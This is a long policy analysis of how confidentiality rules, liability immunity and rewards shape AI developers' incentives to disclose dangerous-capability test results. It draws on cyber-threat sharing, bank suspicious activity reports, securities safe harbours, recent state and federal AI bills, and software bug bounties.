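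Some evidence points the other way. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), led by the intelligence community's inspector general, found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. But it covers several channels besides CISA's service and mostly assesses whether agencies followed the Act. The Homeland Security inspector general's latest request for feedback went to 135 participants. The ten companies that replied called the service useful, but participants who find it useful are probably more likely to reply.

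The Act did not reward companies for the quality of the indicators they sent. A company got the same legal protection for a bare internet address as for a careful account of an attack, which took more work and revealed more about the company's own weaknesses. An AI law that protected every confidential report equally would give developers the same incentive to send minimal reports.

The Act has also become unreliable. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Mondaq, 2025). It lapsed again early in 2026 before Congress extended it to the end of September (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. A clause in the House's defence bill would renew the Act until 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*,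 2026), but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill.

Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected. A company that discovers something during a lapse must either share it without protection or wait, and waiting defeats the purpose of a warning system. A developer with a dangerous finding would face the same choice if a legislature gave its reports only temporary protection.

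### Suspicious activity reports and the "crying wolf" problem

American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction above a set amount involves crime. Congress gave banks immunity from lawsuits by the customers they report, and banks may not tell those customers about the report. A bank that fails to report can face large penalties. In 2004 the Alabama bank AmSouth agreed to pay $50 million in a case that included unfiled reports.

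A bank therefore risks very little by reporting an innocent customer but a great deal by failing to report a guilty one. By FinCEN's counts, banks and similar lenders filed about 81,000 reports in 1997, about 382,000 in 2004, about 523,000 in 2005 and about 720,000 in 2009. The 2005 rise came the year after the AmSouth case, and FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were filing defensively. In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports, a figure that also covers casinos, money-transfer firms and other businesses.

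The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how high fines for failing to report can make reports less useful. In his model, a bank watches transactions and judges how suspicious each one is, but it can't later prove to the government how suspicious a transaction looked at the time. The government therefore fines the bank whenever an unreported transaction turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it finds less and less suspicious. If it ends up reporting every transaction, the reports no longer help the government tell which ones are suspicious.

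A simplified version shows how this happens. Let q be the chance that a transaction is money laundering, d the chance that the government would discover it without a report, F the fine for not reporting, and c the cost of making a report. The bank reports if:

q × d × F > c

Suppose a report costs a bank $1,000 and the government discovers a tenth of unreported laundering. With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 10% chance of being laundering. A fine of $10 million lowers that threshold to 0.1%.

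Suppose the bank has 100 transactions with a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 20,000 with a 0.2% chance. The government can investigate 500 reports and cannot tell which ones the bank considered most suspicious.

| Fine for not reporting | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases the government finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $1 million | 1,100 | 100 | 45 |
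| $10 million | 21,100 | 140 | 3 |

The highest fine leads banks to report the most criminals but results in the fewest being caught. Immunity has a similar effect. If the risk of customer lawsuits made each report cost a bank $10,000, and immunity cut that cost to $1,000, the bank's threshold for reporting would fall as much as if the fine had increased tenfold.

Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. With a $10 million fine, the bank in this example would go back to sending only its 100 most suspicious cases if each report cost it $100,000. He found the American evidence consistent with his model. But reports can still be useful as their number grows. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks, the Bank Policy Institute found that a median of about 4% of reports led law enforcement to contact the bank again. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because investigators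 can search FinCEN's database without contacting anyone, and the institute represents banks, which would like to file fewer reports. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that about 72% of investigators at six federal agencies had used reports from this system, which include routine reports of large cash transactions.

AI developers would face similar incentives if Congress passed Nathaniel Moran's seven-day reporting duty with heavy penalties for failing to report and full immunity for reporting. The Commerce Department might cope with the number of reports, since there are only a few frontier developers, but it would have more trouble with their length. A developer could send the logs of every test it ran, thousands of pages at a time, and later point out that the alarming result was in them.

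Takáts's model suggests two remedies. Officials could require a developer to rank its findings by seriousness and explain the ranking, which would restore the information lost when every report looks the same. Writing the explanation would also take staff time, which would act like a small fee on each report. The Commerce Department could reserve its largest penalties for developers that hid a result they knew was serious, and treat honest misjudgments more leniently.

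### Proposals for AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for confidential reporting. Developers would report to government, other developers and independent experts. All three groups would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, safety test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. Only government would also receive details of how a developer trains its models.

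For biology, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe how they ran their tests, including the number and skills of the participants and the tools they gave the model. Readers could then tell a serious attempt from a weak one, which they could not do with cyber-threat indicators shared without context. The government would know which company sent each report. Other developers could receive reports with the company's name removed, though Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tests may reveal it.

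A developer would see others' reports only if it contributed its own. This rule gives developers a commercial reason to take part, which NASA's system doesn't need. But a developer could apparently qualify by reporting a minor finding, so the rule gives it no reason to report its worst one. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. They also raise the idea of a deposit that developers would get back if they took part in good faith.

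The paper briefly proposes that a regulation could protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", on the model of environmental and financial rules. This could mean protecting a developer from lawsuits over sharing the information, for instance by a business partner whose secrets were in the report, or from lawsuits over the danger that the report describes. Congress chose the first, narrower kind of protection in 2015. A developer worried about lawsuits from victims of an attack would gain little from it, and would need at least a bar on using the report as evidence.

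*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focuses on what happens after a report arrives. It proposes that Congress appoint a coordinator to receive reports of AI capabilities that could be used for both good and harm. Developers and outside researchers would submit the reports, some required by law and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass the noteworthy ones to "defenders", mainly government agencies that can do something about the danger. If a model was found to be good at attacking hospital networks, for example, the agencies that help hospitals could start work before criminals had a similar model.

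This screening directly addresses the problem of false alarms, provided the coordinator has enough staff to do it. The institute also wants developers, agencies and outside bodies to agree on common terms for reporting and ranking these capabilities. Without them, one company could rate a risk "moderate" while another rates the same risk "critical".

In July 2026 the White House launched a related clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run to collect and prioritise software flaws, many of them found by AI. CISA uses it to check reports and remove duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the agency needed it because AI was finding a rising number of flaws. GOLD EAGLE passes selected reports to a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs, so, as in aviation,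 a body other than the regulator handles some of the reports.

GOLD EAGLE deals with flaws in other people's software, not with findings about what an AI model can do. Soon after the launch, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the government had not explained which confidentiality protections applied to submissions. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the project depends on the 2015 Act, which may lapse within days. Even if Congress renews the Act, it would have to write new protections for a clearinghouse like the one IAPS proposes, because a model's score on a biology test isn't a cyber threat indicator.

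### Whether confidential reports would replace publication

A developer that can meet its duty by reporting privately to the government has less reason to tell anyone else. If publishing a finding costs $50 million, a confidential report costs $5 million, and the law accepts either, nearly every developer will choose the confidential report. The public could then know less than it does under California's present rules, even though the developer could truthfully say it had informed the authorities.

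Officials would also become the only outsiders able to judge the finding. They may lack the expertise, or they may want to keep it quiet for their own reasons, such as to use the capability themselves. Independent biologists couldn't point out that a trial was too short, and hospitals couldn't prepare for an attack they hadn't heard about. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee the developer a calm response. Amazon raised its Fable 5 findings with officials in private, and the export-control order still followed.

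Details that would help attackers shouldn't be public, at least at first, and the full protocol of a successful virology trial might be dangerous for decades. If developers could report findings only by publishing them, they would have a legitimate reason to leave out the details an expert needs to check the result.

With layered reporting, the developer publishes a summary, gives officials a full version at the same time, and releases more of the full version later, so it doesn't have to choose between publishing and reporting confidentially.

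| Layer | Who sees it, and when | What it would contain for a virology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone, at once | The model, the kind of danger, the date, the number of participants and runs, whether safeguards were on, the main result and any results that point the other way |
| Full confidential report | Officials and approved experts, at once | The complete protocol, the model's answers, the graders' notes and the developer's reasoning |
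| Delayed release | Everyone, by a fixed date | Everything in the full report except instructions that would still help an attacker |

Parts of this layered approach already exist. Illinois will require a redacted public version of each safety audit and a full version that officials can request. NASA's aviation reporting system separates its layers by removing names, because the pilot's identity is the sensitive part of a report. In AI reports the method is the sensitive part, so technical details would have to be removed instead.

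Software security provides a model for the delay. The coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first contacts the software's maker, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. The delay protects users while the maker works on a repair, and the deadline stops the maker from postponing the repair indefinitely. Anthropic trained a filter against the Amazon jailbreak in less than three weeks, so 45 days would have been long enough in that case. A capability result has no equivalent repair, but a developer can tighten its filters or restrict access during the delay.

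The fixed date matters because a developer can almost always find a reason to wait. OpenAI's disclosure framework sets no deadline for its most complex cases. Under a layered system, the developer could ask for more time, but someone else should decide, and the public summary should record each extension and who approved it.

The public summary also shows that a test took place, so a developer can't pretend it never ran the test, which it could do in Dye's model. Like other disclosure duties, layered reporting could discourage testing unless developers are required to test.

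The public summary also creates legal risk for the developer, because plaintiffs can quote it in court even if the law protects the confidential report. A cautious lawyer will therefore cut it down to a few empty sentences. Officials can limit this by specifying what the summary must include and checking it against the full report they hold. A legislature could also offer immunity for the published summary.

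## Immunity from lawsuits in exchange for published safety reports

Legislators in Congress, Illinois and California have proposed protecting AI developers from lawsuits if they publish safety documents or pass an outside review, but none of these protections has become law so far. The Illinois bill would have protected a developer from lawsuits over the worst catastrophes even if its report left out its most alarming test result. American securities law has offered companies a similar exchange since 1995. Companies that feared lawsuits wrote more warnings, but judges have tended to accept long, vague ones.

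### How a lawsuit would run without protection

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, and the victims' families sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their losses. The developer would probably argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that the criminal alone was responsible.

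A published test result weakens the first argument, because it is evidence of what the developer knew. But a system card can help the developer show that it took reasonable care, because it describes the tests and the filters the developer added after them. A warning may also defeat a claim from a customer who read and ignored it, though it is little use against claims from bystanders, who never agreed to the risk.

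Publishing a safety report helps plaintiffs most at the start of a case. An American judge can dismiss a lawsuit before discovery if the complaint contains too few facts, and a published result gives plaintiffs a specific fact to cite. Once discovery begins, they can demand the developer's internal records anyway.

Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. A study summarised by the American Accounting Association distinguishes the threat of lawsuits over misstatements, which discourages companies from disclosing, from the threat of lawsuits over insufficient disclosure, which encourages them to disclose. An AI developer that hid a danger could face a claim for failing to warn. If a legislature bars both kinds of claim, it removes a reason to publish as well as a reason to stay silent.

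### What Illinois SB 3444 offered

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

The immunity covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Victims of a human hacker who used a model as a tool could therefore usually still sue. The threshold also meant that families could sue over a weapon that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not over one that killed 100.

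The bill would not have given a developer immunity for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a known serious risk, so the bill would have blocked claims based on ordinary carelessness.

To qualify, a developer had to publish two documents. One was a safety protocol with a "high-level summary" of its testing procedures, danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, use of outside testers and plans for monitoring the model. The developer had to follow this protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so on that wording it could abandon its monitoring plans after release and keep its immunity, unless a court found this reckless.

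The other document, a transparency report, had to identify the model, summarise the results of tests conducted under the protocol, and describe the steps taken to address any risks. The developer chose which tests went into the protocol. The bill set no minimum effort for elicitation, and the report did not have to mention tests outside the protocol.

A developer could redact either document as necessary to protect the model's security, trade secrets and "proprietary information". It didn't have to explain the redactions or show the full text to anyone. It could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

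The bill also treated some developers as having complied if they had produced a similar protocol and done one of two things:

- They could agree to be bound by the EU's requirements for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the EU Code publish summaries only where necessary, so the public might learn less this way than from the Illinois report. The bill also required only the agreement, with no evidence that the developer was keeping to it.
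- They could agree to let a US federal agency study their models and help it evaluate them. The agreement had to allow the government to release information about its evaluations of publicly released models, but the government didn't have to release any.

A developer that chose the federal agreement had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement met these terms. The bill banned false statements and material omissions in that certification. It had no other rule against omissions, even for the transparency report, and it did not require any official or auditor to compare that report with the developer's test records.

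### A true summary without the worst result

Suppose a developer runs ten biological tests under its testing protocol. In nine, the model gives little help, but in the tenth, people without training use it to write a weapon protocol that experts consider workable. The developer adds a filter and releases the model. It truthfully reports that most of its biological tests showed no significant help and that it has added filters to reduce the remaining risk. Later, somebody gets past the filter and kills 300 people.

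The developer has published a protocol, followed it until release, summarised its results and described what it did about the risk. The families could argue that a summary that omits the most important result does not count as one. But SB 3444 did not say what a summary must include, and the developer could reply that every summary leaves something out.

The families could still try to prove recklessness. Their best evidence would be the tenth test, which is in the developer's files. Suppose they would have a 20% chance of proving recklessness if the developer had published that result. If the developer left it out, they would first have to obtain the records, but proof of the concealment would then raise their chance to 50%. With a 25% chance of getting the records, their overall chance is 12.5%. The developer is better off leaving out the result unless the families have more than a 40%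 chance of getting the records.

The exception for recklessness is reasonable in itself, since few people would want to protect a reckless developer. But in this bill, it gave developers a reason to omit their most alarming results, and omitting them did not make immunity harder to get.

### Arguments over the bill

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told Illinois legislators that inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. A spokesperson said the bill focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. These are arguments for uniform rules more than for immunity. A better argument for immunity is that developers will publish more if plaintiffs can't use their reports against them, but this holds only if the reports contain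 something plaintiffs could use.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. He also objected to copying the American approach to nuclear accidents, in which the government helps cover the largest losses. He said that AI regulators, unlike nuclear regulators, do not yet have a reasonably clear idea of how to prevent disasters.

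The nuclear system also provides money for victims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. SB 3444 created no fund, so the families of the 300 victims would get nothing from the developer unless they proved intent or recklessness. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would encourage insurers to estimate the risks. Insurers would also have a financial reason to ask about the tenth test.

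Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI project, said 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question did not mention that developers would have to publish anything in return, so the poll is weak evidence of what people think of the exchange.

The bill also required little new disclosure in return for immunity. When Cunningham filed it, California's SB 53 already required similar documents from the largest developers. SB 3444 let developers qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" law, so a developer might have gained immunity in Illinois without publishing anything new.

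Cunningham wrote in April that the final version of the bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee without a recorded committee vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) page. In July the state enacted SB 315, which relies on audits and fines.

### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis (R-Wyoming) introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The RISE Act, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. If a doctor relied on a wrong dose from an AI system, the injured patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The Act would not protect developers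 from lawsuits over most of the harms that dangerous-capability findings concern, such as terrorist attacks, because those harms don't come from professionals serving clients.

Its disclosure rules are stricter than those in SB 3444. Before deployment, a developer would have to publish a model card covering the model's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden system prompts and guidance for human raters during training. The developer would have to give professionals separate documentation of known limitations and failures.

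A developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and only from the specification, and would have to publish a written justification for each redaction. Readers would then know that something was missing and why, which SB 3444 did not guarantee.

The RISE Act requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". This would penalise a developer whose card was less rigorous than the others, but if every developer left out the same kind of result, they would all still meet this standard. The Act also doesn't require anyone to check a card against the developer's records, though it preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

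A developer would have no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. It could also lose immunity by failing to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a material new failure. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its system miscalculates children's doses, and it publishes nothing. It would still be immune if a doctor gave a child a harmful dose on 20 March, but not if this happened on 20 April and an update would have prevented it. The deadline gives developers a continuing reason to report failures, but also a reason not to look for them, because the 30 days start only when a failure is discovered.

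Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office presented the Act as a way to help professionals choose AI tools and said it did not create blanket immunity. The bill attracted no co-sponsors, and AIP's page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on it after its introduction. Congress had not voted on the bill by 1 December 2025, when it was supposed to take effect.

### How California dropped its legal defence

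As amended, California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private safety certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page shows how successive versions weakened the connection between certification and liability.

| Version | Effect on a lawsuit | What an injured person would face |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Certification is an affirmative defence | The claim fails if the model was certified when the injury happened |
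| Next version | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care | The injured person must produce evidence to overcome the presumption |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | The injured person proves the case in the usual way, and the audit is one piece of evidence |

The first version would have protected a developer that published nothing, as long as it had a certificate. However, a certifier with access to the developer's records could have found a biological test that a published summary left out. The value of the defence would have depended on how thoroughly the certifier checked those records.

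The final text no longer includes a legal defence. A developer can tell a jury about an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law, but the jury can still find that the developer was careless. The clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed" and does not mention the findings. A plaintiff who wanted to show that the auditor had found a serious danger would need the audit report itself.

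SB 813 now mainly concerns the quality of auditors. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, covering their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to hire such an organization, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

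California enacted AB 1405 at the same time, creating a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, the law bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summary, registered auditors must meet standards of independence and sign a statement that they followed the law. Together, the laws could make a future legal defence safer to offer, because a legislature could tie it to auditors that the state has already vetted.

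### The 1995 safe harbour for company forecasts

In 1995 Congress worried that lawsuits were discouraging companies from sharing forecasts with investors, so it created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as earnings projections, in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Under the U.S. Code, a company is protected from private lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the actual results materially different. It is also protected if the plaintiff fails to prove that the person responsible for the forecast actually knew it was false.

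Either condition is enough, so courts typically dismiss a claim when the warnings are adequate, without asking what the company knew, as Cazier, McMullin and Treu explain in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018). On this reading, an executive can escape liability for a forecast he knows to be false. Congress excluded some riskier situations from this protection, including initial public offerings. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still sue.

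A direct copy of this safe harbour would not protect an AI test score, because the score describes a past result, but it might protect a prediction that a filter will stop most misuse. The warnings are a more useful comparison, because Congress made them a condition of protection in 1995 and lawmakers want AI developers to warn the public about danger.

Congress did not define "meaningful", but a congressional report accompanying the Act said that boilerplate would not be enough. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a case in which the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the ruling requires discovery about the warnings unless they identified the risk that came about. Some lawyers expected the ruling to ruin the safe harbour, but the firm wrote that it had not.

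### Whether the warnings became boilerplate

In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) studied the warnings in companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2010. They estimated each company's risk of a securities fraud lawsuit, then compared 181 high-risk companies with 112 low-risk ones. Until 2005 the warnings were voluntary, and the safe harbour was the main legal reason to include them. After that, the SEC required most public companies to disclose their main risks.

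While warnings were voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote longer ones, revised them more from year to year and used more readable language. Their warnings were also more informative about how volatile the shares would be. The median length of low-risk companies' warnings never exceeded 600 words until the SEC made warnings mandatory. The gap between the two groups then narrowed, and their warnings became equally informative. Riskier companies may have had more to warn about, although the researchers controlled for other differences. Still, the pattern suggests that immunity encourages disclosure mainly among companies that expect to need it.

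The median length of the high-risk companies' warnings also grew, from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. Nelson and Pritchard measured copying between two years' warnings by dividing the number of three-word sequences found in both by the number found in either. The median score was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. If the warnings were equally long in both years, about 76% and 87% of the sequences carried over. Some of this repetition is legitimate, because a company can face the same risk for years.

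Cazier, McMullin and Treu studied 144 lawsuits, covering 231 annual filings, in which a judge ruled on whether the warnings were adequate for the safe harbour. They measured specificity by counting names, places, dates and amounts. Filings at the 75th percentile for length were 7.6% less likely to be ruled inadequate than those at the 25th, and filings at the 75th percentile for vagueness were 13.7% less likely. Judges were more lenient towards long, vague warnings, which Congress had tried to discourage.

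Cazier and colleagues suggest that vague warnings cover more possible outcomes, and that judges sometimes take length as a sign of substance. One judge pointed out that Motorola's warnings ran to more than eight pages. When judges rejected warnings, their most common reason was that the company had omitted a material risk, so lawyers have much more reason to add a paragraph than to remove one. The researchers caution that their results are correlations, and that the longer, vaguer filings may have been better in ways the study did not measure.

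Boilerplate has causes other than the safe harbour. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) examined 20 years of IPO documents, which the safe harbour does not cover. On average, 10% more boilerplate saved a company $65,000 in legal fees but was associated with as much as $5 million to $6 million in lost value when it sold its shares. More boilerplate was also associated with more lawsuits. Vague warnings might both attract lawsuits and help companies win them, though the two studies used different kinds of document.

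The 1995 law seems to have encouraged companies to share more forecasts. Research summarised by HKUST (2022) found that companies that had avoided disclosing their risks before 2005 issued more forward-looking statements once they had to disclose them. Managers apparently felt safer making forecasts when the required warnings were already in place, though investors often found those warnings hard to use.

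The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in February 2026 that regulators had expected "two or three pages" of risk factors in 2005, but that lawyers now wrote these sections for other lawyers. He suggested a new safe harbour for companies that leave out widely known events likely to affect most businesses, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, responded that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how each company is exposed to it, Bloomberg Government reported. Similarly, readers of AI safety reports already know that AI could help someone make a weapon, and want to know how much a particular model helps.

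### When immunity produces information

Suppose a developer can publish an alarming result or leave it out of an otherwise complete report. If it leaves the result out, it expects lawsuits over that danger to cost $30 million on average. If it publishes, the expected cost rises to $50 million because plaintiffs have better evidence. Publishing also costs $10 million in lost business, regardless of the law.

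| Legal rule | Cost of leaving the result out | Cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $30m | $60m |
| Plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence | $30m | $40m |
| Immunity for any published summary | $0 | $10m |
| Immunity only for dangers the report describes | $30m | $10m |

The developer publishes the result only under the last rule. SB 3444 followed the third rule, apart from its exception for recklessness. Under that rule, a developer loses much less by publishing the result, but it loses even less by leaving the result out, so the public gets a document without it. *Asher* is closer to the last rule, because a company could avoid discovery about its warnings if those warnings had named the risk that later occurred.

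Even the last rule works only if the developer takes the threat of lawsuits seriously. A developer that expected lawsuits to cost it less than $10 million would leave the result out, much as the low-risk companies wrote little before 2005. Such lawsuits are still mostly hypothetical, so some developers may see the threat as remote. A duty to publish would affect those developers more than an offer of immunity would.

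The last rule also encourages developers to list every imaginable danger. A sentence such as "this model may assist with biological misuse" would cover almost any attack without giving readers any new information. Immunity would have to depend on specific results that someone could check against the test records.

Immunity also weakens the developer's reason to fix the danger. A developer could publish an alarming score, release the model unchanged and leave victims to bear the losses. An exception for recklessness would discourage this, but it would make publishing risky again, because the published score would help prove that the developer knew about the danger. A legislature could reduce this conflict by stating that a developer is not reckless merely because it knew of a danger, provided it reported the danger fully and took reasonable steps against it before releasing the model.

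## Reputation, money and regulatory credit as rewards

Even with complete immunity from lawsuits, a developer can lose business by publishing an alarming result. A reward could make up for that loss, but rewarding alarming results encourages people to exaggerate. Software companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws had a related problem in 2025 and 2026, when people used AI to send them thousands of worthless reports.

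### Paying for dangers, tests or confirmed reports

Suppose a government pays developers $2 million for every danger they report. A thorough biology test that costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a real danger would lose a developer $800,000 on average. Spending $100,000 to make a weak result look alarming would earn the developer $1.9 million. A developer could also split one minor weakness into five reports and collect $10 million.

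The government could instead pay $1.2 million for every thorough test, whatever the result. A developer that tests properly would then make a $200,000 profit even if it found nothing, so it would have no reason to exaggerate. But it could make more by skimping, because a $100,000 test that passed for a thorough one would bring a profit of $1.1 million. To remove that incentive, inspectors would have to catch at least three-quarters of the weak tests.

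A third option is to pay the $2 million only after independent experts confirm the danger, perhaps a year later. Suppose they confirm 90% of real dangers and 5% of exaggerated ones. An exaggerated report then only breaks even, while a developer with a real finding can expect $1.8 million. But few developers would run a new test for this reward, because nine out of ten tests find nothing and so would not earn it.

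| What the government pays for | Average gain from a thorough test, honestly reported | Average gain from an exaggerated report |
|---|---|---|
| $2m for any reported danger | −$0.8m | +$1.9m |
| $1.2m for a thorough test, whatever the result | +$0.2m | −$0.1m |
| $2m for a confirmed danger | −$0.82m | $0 |
| $1.2m for the test and $2m for a confirmed danger | +$0.38m | $0 |

The second and fourth rows assume that inspectors recognise every weak test. The combination works best in this example because one payment covers the search and the other rewards accuracy.

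A large developer can easily wait a year for $2 million, but the delay could be hard on a small outside team with salaries to pay. The experts would also need access to the model as it was before the developer fixed the danger.

The table leaves out the cost of publishing. In the earlier example, a developer with immunity still lost $10 million in business, so a $2 million reward would not change its decision. Cash rewards of this size could pay for more testing, but they could not persuade a large developer to publish its worst result.

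### Rankings, contracts and lighter supervision

A public transparency ranking rewards high-scoring companies through the customers, investors and recruits who prefer them. The best-known ranking is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile from 100 indicators of what AI companies disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025, which may explain part of the fall, but the ranking has not produced steady improvement.

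An index like this measures whether a company discloses something, so a company can raise its score with the disclosures that take the least effort or do it the least harm. For example, a developer could earn credit for describing a biology trial that was too weak to find anything. A ranking would be harder to game if it gave points for the effort put into elicitation and for publishing results that made the developer look worse.

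Governments could also favour developers that publish dangerous-capability findings when they buy AI services. Taxpayers would pay more whenever the favoured bid was not the cheapest. Suppose a $200 million contract brings a 20% profit, and a good disclosure record raises a developer's chance of winning it by ten percentage points. The record is then worth $4 million in expected profit. Officials who buy software can check that a bidder has submitted a safety report, but few can judge a virology protocol, so bidders would write reports to satisfy a checklist. A developer might also fear that an alarming result would deter the buyer.

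The European Union offers lighter supervision to companies that sign its Code of Practice. The European Commission says signatories will have a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. In guidelines from July 2025, it said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other companies could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

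The Commission provides this reward by scrutinising signatories somewhat less. Signatories get no immunity, and OpenAI's signature did not prevent the investigation into its report on the Hugging Face breach. The benefit depends on following the Code as a whole, so a developer gains nothing extra by reporting a particular danger. It could sign, produce every required document and still put little effort into its tests. The AI Office can discover this only by reading the detailed evaluation records, which is the kind of scrutiny signatories hope to avoid.

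### What software bug bounties show about cash

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a company's software. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). Companies normally pay only after their own staff have confirmed a flaw, as in the third row of the table. They therefore don't pay for invalid reports, but their staff still spend time checking them.

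Turso, a database company, closed its bug bounty in May 2026. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* recounts the company's explanation that a bad report took perhaps a minute to generate but hours for its staff to deal with. Suppose each report costs its sender $1, a confirmed flaw earns $1,000, and one report in 500 is right. The sender spends $500 for every $1,000 earned. If each report takes two hours to check, the company needs 1,000 hours of staff time to find one flaw.

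Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026. Most were false alarms or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Its competitor HackerOne received 46,947 reports that month, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, and that share had held steady, according to Rice's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. At that share, the number of invalid reports would still have risen from about 20,000 a month to 35,000.

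The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, tried several ways to deal with AI-written bug reports before ending their bounty in January 2026. They asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little, LWN reported.

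Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI models were also improving. The Linux kernel's security team pays no bounties, but its reports also rose, from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and a developer quoted by Willison (2026) said that most were now correct. Better models therefore probably explain much of curl's improvement.

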